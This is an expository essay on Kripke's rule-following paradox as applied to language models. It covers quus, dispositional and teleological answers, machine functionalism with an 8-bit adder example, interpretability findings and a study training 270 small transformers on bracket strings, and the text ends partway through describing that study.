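# What fixes how a language model follows a rule: training, community practice and Kripke's paradox

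## The puzzle about following a rule, and how language models are trained

The rule-following problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of language about how a limited number of examples, explanations and past uses could settle how a word or rule applies to cases that nobody has yet met. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). A rule here is anything that sorts possible applications into correct and incorrect ones, whether or not those applications ever come up. Researchers have recently applied the puzzle to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model also learns from finitely many examples and then produces outputs for new inputs.

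### Wittgenstein's pupil

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has, by the usual tests, mastered the natural numbers. His teacher then teaches him to write other series when given orders of the form "+n". For "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. He passes exercises and tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

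When the teacher protests, the pupil does not understand the complaint. He thought this was what he was supposed to do, and he may even point to the earlier part of the series and say that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples again does not help, because he accepts them all. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes the order as other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", much as someone might respond to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

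Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but asks whether the teacher also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034. The teacher cannot have thought of every such step, because there are infinitely many. He might reply that he meant something general, that the pupil should always skip one number and write the next, and that all the steps follow from this. But he and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence once the series has reached 1000.

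The teacher did know, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come after 1000. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein takes this to mean that the teacher would have said 1002 if someone had asked him. He argues against the stronger idea that the teacher's mind had somehow flown ahead and taken every step of the series before the pupil wrote anything down.

### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke moved the difficulty from a pupil to a competent adult. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums; Kripke picks a low one to keep the arithmetic easy.) She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A "bizarre" sceptic tells her that if she wants to use the plus sign as she used it in the past, she should answer 5. On his hypothesis, her plus sign never stood for addition. It stood for a function that Kripke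 calls quaddition, or "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Her record of past sums can't prove him wrong. The whole numbers from 0 to 56 make 3,249 ordered pairs, and plus and quus give the same result for every pair. Even if she had worked through them all, each of her answers would have been right under both functions. A longer record wouldn't help, because for any finite list of sums, infinitely many functions match the list but differ from addition for some pair of numbers outside it.

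Kripke calls the hypothesis wild and does not think it is true, but he takes it that if it is false, something about the woman must make it false, and he wants to know what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 might be the correct answer. In the arithmetical sense, it is correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and the sceptic agrees. In the other sense, which Kripke calls metalinguistic, it is correct only if the plus sign, as she uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic challenges the claim that 125 is correct in this second sense.

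Kripke finds that the same problem arises if she gives the natural reply that she learned a method of addition, not a list of results. The method is to line up the digits, add each column from the right, and carry when a column passes nine. These instructions consist of words, which she has also followed on only finitely many occasions. Perhaps by "carry" she meant an operation that matches carrying in sums of small numbers but differs from it in sums of larger ones. If she explains "carry" in other words, the sceptic can raise the same doubt about those words.

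The puzzle applies to all of language, though numbers make it tidier. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of a visitor who finds a table at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. The word "table" seems obviously to apply to it. But suppose that in the past the visitor meant *tabair* by "table", where a tabair is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is there. He had never thought about the Eiffel Tower when he learned the word, and everything he had called a table until that day was also a tabair.

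### What would answer him

The sceptic asks for a fact of any kind. It could be something the woman did, something in her brain or her experience, or a relation between her and an abstract object. But it has to meet two requirements.

The fact has to pick out addition over an infinite range of cases, so that 4 goes with 2 + 2, 110 with 55 + 55, and 125 with 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition. A rule's extension is the full range of its correct applications. The fact must also make 125 the answer she *should* give if she is to keep to what she meant, whether or not she *will* give it. People who mean addition by the plus sign often get sums wrong. Boghossian (1989) explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that meaning something by an expression does not guarantee that a speaker will apply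 it correctly, only that there is a fact about whether she has.

Philosophers disagree about how much that "should" implies. Boghossian takes it to be a new name for a familiar idea, that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others take Kripke to claim that meanings impose real obligations on speakers, and that several of them deny that meanings do this. The puzzle needs only Boghossian's weaker reading, because if nothing would count as getting 68 + 57 wrong, the woman was not following a rule when she got it right.

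Kripke considers several candidates: what the speaker is disposed to answer, the workings of a machine that embodies addition, the greater simplicity of the addition hypothesis, a special feeling, a mental image, an irreducible state of meaning addition, and the grasp of an abstract sense. He argues on the sceptic's behalf that all of them fail. The sceptic talks only about past meaning, because he needs words with a present meaning to state his case. But the argument would apply to present meaning too, since by tomorrow today's use will be part of a finite past. Kripke found the resulting conclusion, that nobody ever means anything by any word, "insane and intolerable", and devoted the rest of the book to a way of living with the argument that led to it.

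### Why it is not a problem about knowledge

Someone who comes into a classroom and finds "2, 4, 6" on the board may wonder which series the teacher had in mind. This is ordinary uncertainty, because the visitor lacks information that the teacher can supply.

Kripke's sceptic allows the woman perfect memory and complete access to her past behaviour, her mind and her body. If she still cannot find anything that made addition what she meant, ignorance is not to blame. Boghossian describes the result as a constitutive problem in an epistemological guise. It is a doubt about whether there was any fact about what she meant, presented as a doubt about how anyone could know it. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, quotes Kripke as saying that even an omniscient God would find nothing to settle whether she meant plus or quus. Kripke adds that bringing God in is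 "merely a dramatic device" for denying that there is any such fact.

Hannah Ginsborg, whose view Miller sets out and then attacks, reads him differently. She thinks the argument depends on a lack of knowledge. The sceptic first shows that the woman does not know she ought to say 125, given how she has used the sign before. He then adds that a person who does not know how to go on with a sign does not mean anything by it. This is a serious alternative, and it fits Wittgenstein's interest in what it is to know how to continue a series. But her version also concludes that there is no fact of meaning, so the dispute is about how the sceptic reaches that conclusion.

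The contrast with David Hume is more important, because his problem also involves finite examples and unseen cases. Hume asked what justifies people in expecting the cases they have not observed to resemble the ones they have. A follower of Hume who watched the woman doing sums would wonder whether she would give the correct sum for 68 + 57, as she has for every problem so far. Once she says 125, his question about that case is settled. Her answer does not settle the question for Kripke's sceptic, who never doubted that she would say 125 but claims that it is a mistake.

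Kripke used a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to distinguish a question about meaning from one about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Goodman used the word to ask about induction. Grass has so far been grue as well as green, so why not predict that it will stay grue and turn blue? Hacking (2009), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, highlights Kripke's remark that the word can also be used to ask about meaning. The question is then whether people who said "green" all these years meant green or grue, with no doubt about the colour of next year's grass.

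### How a language model comes to be

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how it works. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

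The weights start out random, so the network's predictions are useless at first. Pretraining improves the predictions. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, has the network predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. After "To be or not to", for instance, a good network gives a high probability to "be". A formula called the loss function measures how far off the prediction was, and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It repeats this across what may be trillions of words. Nobody writes a rule of addition into the network. The collection contains some sums, and they affect the weights in the same way as the rest of the text.

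Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then make it more useful by fine-tuning, which means adjusting its weights further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, typically requests with suitable responses. They usually also have people rank alternative responses, then adjust the weights again to favour the kind people preferred.

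Once the developers stop adjusting the weights, they release the model, either by publishing the weights or by running the model on their own computers and letting customers send it text. The weights normally stay fixed after that. A long conversation changes the model's input, which includes the earlier exchanges, but not its weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction doesn't change the model for other users unless the developers later train on it and release a new version.

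Researchers use "generalisation" to mean what a model does with inputs that its training did not contain. They call an input in distribution if it resembles the training examples, and out of distribution if it differs from them systematically. Millière and Buckner mention an example of the latter involving English verbs, which agree with their subjects ("the keys are", "the key is"). Researchers trained models only on text in which the verb stands right next to its subject, then tested them on sentences in which many words come between the two, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The models still made the verb agree with the subject. But because the subject was always the nearest noun in the training text, that text fitted equally well with a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, which would give "the keys to the cabinet is".

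This is a small-scale version of Kripke's quus example, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make the comparison explicit in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*. In their version, a model's training data correspond to the speaker's finite history of use, and inputs far from that data correspond to 68 + 57. They infer that success on a finite set of test cases, however varied, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule for the cases beyond them. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than Kripke's and would stand even if his sceptic were refuted. A tester who has checked a thousand inputs still lacks sufficient evidence about the next one, which is much closer to Hume's problem of induction. Barman and colleagues insist that Kripke's challenge is distinct from Hume's. The two are easy to confuse when discussing a model, because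 what it "has learned" can mean either what it will do or what it ought to do.

### Three questions about a new input

There is a fact about what a frozen model would output for an input that nobody has ever tried, even if nobody ever runs the test. The model's output is determinate in the sense that the weights and the input together fix the probabilities of the next token, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. If the program picks among likely tokens at random, they fix how often each reply would come up.

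Whether its training made that output inevitable is a separate question. If the developers had started from other random weights, or presented the same examples in another order, the model might have treated the new input differently. *Philosophical Investigations* allows that an order such as "add 3" can completely determine every step for certain people, in the sense that their training has led them all to take the same step at the same point. This is a claim about the effects of training, and an experimenter can check it for networks by training many of them and comparing the results.

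The remaining question is what would make the model's output correct. The output can be correct only if some fact determines which output would be right, so that the model could be wrong.

An invented example shows how different the first and last of these questions are. An engineer trains a small network on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers below 57, freezes it, and enters "68 + 57 =" several times. It always outputs 5. That is a mistake if the network was supposed to add, but correct if it was supposed to quadd. Every training example fits both functions, and the network outputs 5 whichever one it was supposed to compute. She then trains a second network on the same examples from different starting weights. This one always outputs 125, which would be a mistake if it was supposed to quadd. The two networks also show that the training examples did not make either output inevitable.

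Anyone in the engineer's place would say, with good reason, that the first network is wrong, because she wanted an adding program and typed the sign that everybody uses for addition. But that reason depends on her intentions and other people's use of the sign rather than on the network's output, and Kripke's sceptic was already asking about intentions and signs. He would ask what made *her* plus sign stand for addition, since she too has done only finitely many sums.

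Verheggen finds the issues that Kripke raised as unresolved after four decades of argument as when he introduced them. Dispositionalists answer that a speaker's dispositions to use a word fix what she means by it. Non-reductionists such as Boghossian hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, which cannot be explained by facts of another kind. Others look to shared practice. On the "sceptical solution" that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about the speaker settles what she means, but her community may say that she means addition if her answers agree with its own often enough. Collectivists hold that correct and incorrect uses exist only within a shared practice.

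## An adding machine: do a system's own workings fix its rule?

A disposition is what a person or thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass that nobody drops is still fragile. On the dispositional answer to Kripke, the woman who has never worked out 68 + 57 meant addition by her plus sign because she would have said 125 if asked. This answer relies on more than her record of past sums, and it treats her rather like an adding machine, whose construction settles what it will do with sums nobody has entered yet.

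### Three objections to the dispositional answer

Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition to match addition for every pair of numbers she can add and to give 5 for all other pairs, and every answer she would give then fits both functions.

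People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically fails to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that works like addition without carrying, rather than addition, and 28 is its correct value. She could then never be systematically wrong about sums, because any systematic error would count as correct for the function she meant.

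Kripke's remaining objection is that what she would say differs from what she should say. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, quotes his example of a person who blurts out a number whenever she sees an asterisk between two numbers, though the asterisk means nothing to her. If her brain works deterministically, she would blurt out a definite number for each pair. Her dispositions for the asterisk are then as definite as her dispositions for the plus sign, yet none of her asterisk answers is right or wrong.

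### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke applied similar reasoning to machines in a long footnote to his 1982 book and in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from the transcript of one of those lectures, given in Austria, in which Kripke spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a program, in which "carry one" is the same step whether a machine performs it with gears or with electric pulses. If the brain multiplies by running a multiplication program, they must explain what makes a physical thing count as running that program.

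A functionalist might say that a thing multiplies if it gives the product of any two numbers. A device with a fixed amount of memory can't do this, because multiplying longer numbers takes more memory. It can add numbers of any length if it takes in their digits one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry.

Turing machines have unlimited memory, but they are abstract objects, and Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name for them. Any physical device that runs such a program has limited memory and will eventually jam or wear out. Burgess therefore defines "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some N and 0 otherwise, and makes N larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No device will ever produce an output that fits multiplication but not nultiplication.

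Kripke argues that we can't settle which function the device computes by saying that it *would* give the product of larger numbers if it didn't malfunction. Malfunctioning is not a physical property like mass or temperature. A device malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, so it malfunctions only relative to a program. A gear that sticks is a fault in a multiplying machine, but could be a working part of a machine for some stranger function. Burgess considers this response the most crucial point in the lecture. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) describes the resulting circle, in which an observer has to idealise a device's behaviour by discounting its breakdowns to work out which function it computes, but can identify the breakdowns only by already knowing that function.

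People rarely notice this circle because the machines they use have designers, and the owner of a faulty calculator can consult the manual. Kripke asked his audience to imagine instead an object that had just fallen from the sky. Two engineers might agree about every part of it and everything it would do, yet disagree about whether it was broken, and nothing in the object would prove either of them wrong. For an ordinary machine, the designer's intentions determine whether it is broken, though a sceptic who doubts that anyone means addition will doubt that designers do. Users may also help determine this. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to everyday computers and leaves open which users get to stipulate what a computer computes.

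### An 8-bit adder

The argument works even with small numbers and a machine that has no worn parts. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes in two eight-digit binary numbers and puts out eight binary digits, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose someone enters 200 (11001000 in binary) and 100 (01100100). The circuit adds the columns from the right, carrying where necessary. The sum is 300, or 100101100, which has nine digits. The circuit has only eight output wires, so it loses the leftmost 1, worth 256, and puts out 00101100, or 44.

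One description is that the circuit adds, and that here it has overflowed and given a wrong answer. Another is that it adds modulo 256, where counting on from 255 leads back to 0, as on a clock face with 256 positions. On that description 44 is correct. A computer could quickly test all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but the outputs would be the same on either description. The ordinary sum is above 255 for 32,640 of the pairs, so the circuit gives wrong answers for almost half of them if it is an adder, and for none if it is an adder modulo 256.

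Both descriptions are realistic. A shop till that charges 44 pence for items costing 200 and 100 pence is faulty. But the programming language C defines arithmetic on its "unsigned" numbers to wrap round in just this way, so a chip doing that arithmetic would be faulty if it didn't return 44.

A third description comes from the way many computers use the same circuit for negative numbers. By convention, a string that begins with 1 stands for a number below zero, so 11001000 is −56 and the circuit has correctly added −56 and 100. Burgess mentions in passing that whether a device malfunctions depends on how someone interprets its physical states, as well as on the program.

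Many processors also have an extra wire, the carry flag, which switches on when a 1 drops off the end. This doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, because programmers also use the flag to add long numbers in eight-digit pieces, carrying the 1 from each piece into the next.

### Normal operation

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing a function escapes Kripke's circle once it has a minor addition. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes the definition. A system computes a function f if there is a way, In, of reading its physical inputs as numbers, and a way, Out, of reading its physical outputs as numbers, such that physical laws guarantee the following. In certain circumstances, and if the system satisfied "conditions of normal operation" for long enough, any input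 i would lead to an output o for which

Out(o) = f(In(i)).

Stabler's example is a wire that carries electrical pulses from one end to the other. If three pulses go in, three come out, and on his account the wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire cannot carry more than ten pulses and gives no output for longer sequences. He then defines "quidentity", which returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives 0 for any larger number. Stabler would say that the wire would deliver eleven pulses if it went on operating normally. Buechner objects, and Ramos-Díaz agrees, that this assumes that the wire's function is identity. If the wire were a device for computing quidentity, delivering an eleventh pulse would be a malfunction.

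This objection is too quick. As Ramos-Díaz allows in a note, "normal" can mean something purely physical. An engineer can specify a temperature range, a supply voltage and unbroken connections without mentioning any function, and what the device would do under those conditions is then a plain fact. But there is more than one such set of conditions. The 8-bit adder adds modulo 256 and gives 44 if it stays as built and within its rated voltage, but it would give 300 if someone attached another column of the same kind wherever a carry needed one. Both statements are true, and both use only physical terms. Stabler's definition allows the circuit to compute either function, depending on the conditions. That seems acceptable as an account of computing, but it doesn't determine whether 44 is a mistake.

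Philosophers have idealised human dispositions in a similar way. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps the woman is likewise disposed to give the sum of numbers too long for her to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Boghossian's reply, that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same sort of glass, whereas she might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but we wouldn't say she has that ability now.

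Jared Warren's more recent version, from 2020, concentrates on errors. On his view, her rule depends on how she would answer in the great majority of situations where nothing interferes with her thinking, provided that her wrong answers become a vanishing share of the total as she does more sums. This handles slips due to drink or tiredness well, but built-in errors less well. The 8-bit adder returns 44 every time, even in perfect conditions, so a test of this kind would count 44 as correct even in the shopkeeper's till. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland 2024) reports a more general complaint by Andrea Guardo that dispositionalists have no justification for letting some dispositions determine content while leaving out the wider set that includes the mistakes.

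Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis*, addresses a different weakness in many replies to Kripke. They secure a meaning for "plus" or a few other words, but it is unclear how to extend them to a whole language. Sprevak argues that they can be extended if natural language is computable, in a sense he defines, and the Church–Turing thesis holds. According to that thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a step-by-step method. A Turing machine needs only a few simple operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving along a tape, so a philosopher who had secured the meanings of the words for those operations could use them to define many others.

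The 8-bit adder is a fair test of this idea, because it too consists of simple parts. It has one small unit for each column. The unit takes in three binary digits, two from the numbers and one from the carry, so it has only eight possible inputs, and anyone can list what it does with each. The instruction to do the same in every column makes the number of cases infinite. The circuit does it eight times and stops, which returns us to the example's original question of whether it should have gone on. Sprevak's proposal would extend an answer to Kripke from a few words to many, but someone has to supply that initial answer.

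### The outputs of a frozen model

A language model with frozen weights has much in common with the 8-bit adder. It accepts inputs only up to a maximum length, its context window, so the number of possible inputs is finite. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and its window holds 1,000 of them, there are about 10^4,699 different inputs that fill the window. That is far too many to try, but the weights fix a probability for every possible next token after each of these inputs and each shorter one.

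A language model's probabilities do not by themselves fix its reply. Suppose that after "68 + 57 =" a model gives 125 a probability of 0.97 and 135 a probability of 0.02 (and, for simplicity, that each number is a single token). If the program that runs the model always takes the most likely token, it will print 125. If it samples, choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will print 135 about once in fifty attempts. The program's random numbers determine which answer appears on a given attempt, and anyone who records them can in principle reproduce the reply.

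Rounding adds a smaller complication. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, in a format called floating point, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On a machine that kept only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If the machine added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chips that run language models add up enormous numbers of terms, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ because each new token becomes part of the next input.

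So each input has a determinate output only once the weights, software, hardware, order of operations and any random numbers are specified.

A complete record of the model's probabilities for every input would leave no question of induction, because there would be no unobserved cases. It would include the 0.02 probability the model gives 135 as the answer to 68 + 57. It would probably also include many odd results for very long sums, since networks often fail on inputs much longer than their training examples, as *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) notes. But the record would not show whether any of these entries are mistakes. The 135 is a mistake if the model is supposed to add, but the 0.02 is exactly right if the model is supposed to reproduce what people write after "68 + 57 =" and one person in fifty writes 135.

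### Looking inside the network

Feser (2012) set out the machine argument in a blog post, *kripke contra computationalism*. Vincent Torley, a former programmer, objected in the comments that logic gates are not ambiguous, though inputs and outputs may be. He wrote that people who found a calculator on an alien planet could work out whether it was an adding or a quadding machine. Another commenter said that anyone who inspected a typical computer would find that it does not add, because its registers overflow.

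Torley is right that inspection can reveal things that a list of outputs leaves open. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that had learned modular addition. Researchers found that it represents each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock, and combines the angles to get the answer. A single circle is imprecise, because when the answer is 13 it also gives high scores to 12 and 14, so the network does the same calculation on several circles at once, each at a different frequency.

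A full-sized language model offers an even closer parallel to the 8-bit adder. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has published, finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then turning 14 into February, rather than by going round a twelve-month cycle in a single operation. It uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for hours, days and months, then maps the sum to a period of 24, 7 or 12. The researchers traced part of this process to just 28 neurons, though they do not assume that other models work the same way.

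This is a fact about how the model gets its answers that no list of correct months would have revealed, but it doesn't settle what makes an answer correct. The intermediate 14 is the correct sum but not a correct month, and February is the correct reply only because of the question someone asked the model.

In other cases there may be no tidy algorithm to find. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews a dispute over how language models add. Some researchers think models use an algorithm, with identifiable parts for summing columns and passing on carries, while others think they rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial shortcuts. If the second group is right about some model, an observer who tried to infer its rule from its workings would find many shortcuts and no single procedure to idealise. The paper also cites Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons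 for each decimal position and used them to explain why models' errors typically affect a single digit. The same mechanism produces both right and wrong digits, and the researchers can tell which are wrong because they already know arithmetic.

Even how a network works can be hard to tell by inspecting it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar internal representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in the functional structure they have learned.

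### Simpler and more natural rules

A more ambitious solution relies on something outside the system. Quaddition seems an odd thing to mean, so perhaps a speaker follows the simplest rule that fits her answers. Kripke replied that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. The philosopher David Lewis avoided the second difficulty by appealing to the world rather than to human standards. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really are alike. Instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, so he considered addition the more eligible thing to mean and quadding "worse by a disjunction".

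Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond, where a tap on one small spot splits the stone along a plane that was already there. Similarly, a few sums might be enough to pick out an infinite function if reality already contains the divisions between functions. Burgess can offer only an "incredulous stare" in reply. Boghossian, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that facts about naturalness cannot guide a speaker in using a word. Reiland accepts this objection for linguistic meaning but thinks it fails for what a mental state represents, since nobody consciously consults a rule to have a mental state. Reiland's reasoning would also apply to a circuit, which does not consciously consult a rule either.

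*Filter Equivariant Functions* gives mathematical form to a similar idea for functions that turn one list into another. Reversing a list has a certain symmetry. Deleting every 3 from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing the list and then deleting every 3. A quus-like function might reverse lists of up to 20 items and return an empty list for anything longer. If a list has 21 items and exactly one is a 3, deleting the 3 before applying this function gives 20 items, while deleting it afterwards gives none, so requiring the symmetry rules the function out. This is more precise than talk of naturalness, but a sceptic can still ask why a system that has handled only short lists must be following a function that has the symmetry.

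Naturalness works best for ruling out contrived alternatives such as quus. It works less well for the 8-bit adder, because addition modulo 256 is a standard function with no arbitrary exception, and it fits all the circuit's outputs. If the right rule is the most natural one that fits them all, the shopkeeper's till is working correctly. To get the answer the shopkeeper wants, Lewis's followers would have to accept a rule that the circuit departs from almost half the time, or count the shopkeeper's purposes among the facts that the rule has to fit.

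### What a mechanism was selected for

Millikan thinks that purposes are what the dispositional answer lacks, and that they need not come from a designer. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. Its turn follows a rule based on the female's moving image on its retina: subtract a tenth of the image's speed from its angle off centre, then turn through 180 degrees minus the result. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, the fly turns 180 − (60 − 10) = 130 degrees. The fly doesn't represent this rule to itself, but it has a mechanism that spread through the species partly because conforming to the rule helped earlier males catch females and reproduce. For Millikan, this history makes conforming to the rule a biological purpose of the fly, in the same sense that pumping blood is a purpose of the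 heart.

Millikan then invents a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the fly stays put if the image moves clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. If no female had ever passed at such a speed, both rules would fit every successful chase in history. But the exception did not help any ancestor succeed, so an explanation of their success can leave it out, just as an explanation of why a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm can leave out the color. Millikan also supposes that all hoverflies have a blind spot for those speeds, so that the quoverfly rule describes their dispositions perfectly. Even then, a fly that stays put at those speeds is failing to do what the mechanism is for. The standard therefore differs from the disposition, as Kripke demanded, and does not depend on anyone's intentions.

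Burgess would not accept this. He holds that evolution leaves no room for purpose, and that a Darwinian can say what the heart does but not what it is *for*. His disagreement with Millikan is partly about the word "purpose", which she defines by a history of contributing to survival. Feser reports a stronger objection from Buechner, that for any program natural selection might have put into the brain, there is another with equal survival value. Millikan answers with the coat example, but she admits that it assumes an objective difference between simple rules and rules with exceptions tacked on, which rests in turn on a distinction between natural and grue-like properties. She takes that distinction to be common sense and does not defend it, so her account shares part of Lewis's problem.

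Selection can also give an individual purposes that no ancestor had. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid whatever tastes the same. If it ate soap, it acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap, even if the soap was harmless and no rat had ever eaten soap before. Millikan thinks a similar but far more abstract process explains how people come to mean addition by "plus". On her account, evolved ways of forming concepts, applied to ordinary schooling, give people the purpose of adding. She leaves the details, which a sceptic would most like to see, to psychologists.

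A network's training resembles this kind of learning, since it keeps changes to the weights that reduce the loss. In the invented example of the network that had trained on all the sums of numbers below 57 and then answered 5 to 68 + 57, Millikan's approach gives a clear verdict. Giving correct sums is what lowered the loss. An exception for larger numbers contributed nothing, because no larger number ever came up. The 5 is therefore a mistake, like the blind spot, even if every network with that training would produce it. (Which rule a network will in fact pick up from such examples is a question for experiment.)

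For a large language model the verdict is less welcome. Suppose that, in the pretraining text, 97 of every 100 continuations of some sum are correct and the other 3 all contain the same wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p and the wrong one 1 − p, its average loss is

−0.97 log p − 0.03 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p is 0.97. Training thus favours a model that gives the wrong answer 3 per cent of the time over one that always adds correctly. If the mechanism is for whatever reduced the loss, then pretraining gave it the purpose of matching human text, errors included. Fine-tuning on correct answers may add a different purpose, and Millikan's account doesn't obviously settle which should prevail when they conflict.

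Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies her theory to the words a model produces and sets aside whether the model has thoughts. He argues that these words can be meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. "125" would then have its ordinary meaning in a model's reply, but the standard would come from a history of use mostly by people rather than by the model.

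Evolution produced the rat's way of learning, whereas engineers wrote the network's loss function and chose its examples, so the purposes the network acquires in training may trace back to the engineers' purposes. Either way, on Millikan's account, the network's present workings are not enough to give it a purpose. If a machine that set weights at random happened to produce an exact copy of a trained network, the copy would give the same outputs for the same inputs. But it would have no history of selection and so no purpose, and none of its outputs could be a mistake.

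## 270 small networks trained on examples that fit two rules

In the invented example of the engineer, two networks learned the same sums but gave different answers to 68 + 57. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a real experiment of this kind, with brackets instead of sums. They trained 270 small networks on examples that fitted two rules equally well, then tested them on cases where the rules give different answers.

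### Two rules for brackets

Each example is a string of opening and closing brackets, which the network has to label True or False. Under the equal-count rule, a string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order. The nesting rule adds a condition: reading from the left, the closing brackets may never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, a string of n symbols is True under

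equal-count, if o(n) = c(n);

nesting, if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

You can check either rule by keeping a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The equal-count rule requires only that the total end at 0, while the nesting rule also requires that it never drop below 0.

| String | Running total | Equal-count | Nesting |
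|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
| (() | 1, 2, 1 | False | False |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False |

The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested, because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept all strings of this kind out of the training examples. Their True examples were all properly nested, like "(())", and their False examples all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "((()". Every example had an even length, from 2 to 40 symbols. The omitted strings are common, since only one in k + 1 strings with k opening and k closing brackets is properly nested. With 20 of each, the two rules give different answers for 20 out of every 21 strings.

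### What the networks did with new strings

The networks were transformers, like most language models, but they had only about 50,000 to 150,000 weights and produced a label instead of text. Each had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. Attention heads determine how much each position in the string draws on earlier positions. The networks also differed in weight decay, which was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do little to reduce the loss shrink toward zero. Networks in each of the 18 resulting configurations were trained with every combination of five random seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the examples, which makes 15 networks per configuration and 270 in all.

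Every network trained for five passes over the same 200,000 strings and reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds used in training. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of brackets but were not properly nested. A network following the equal-count rule would label all of these True, and one following the nesting rule would label them all False.

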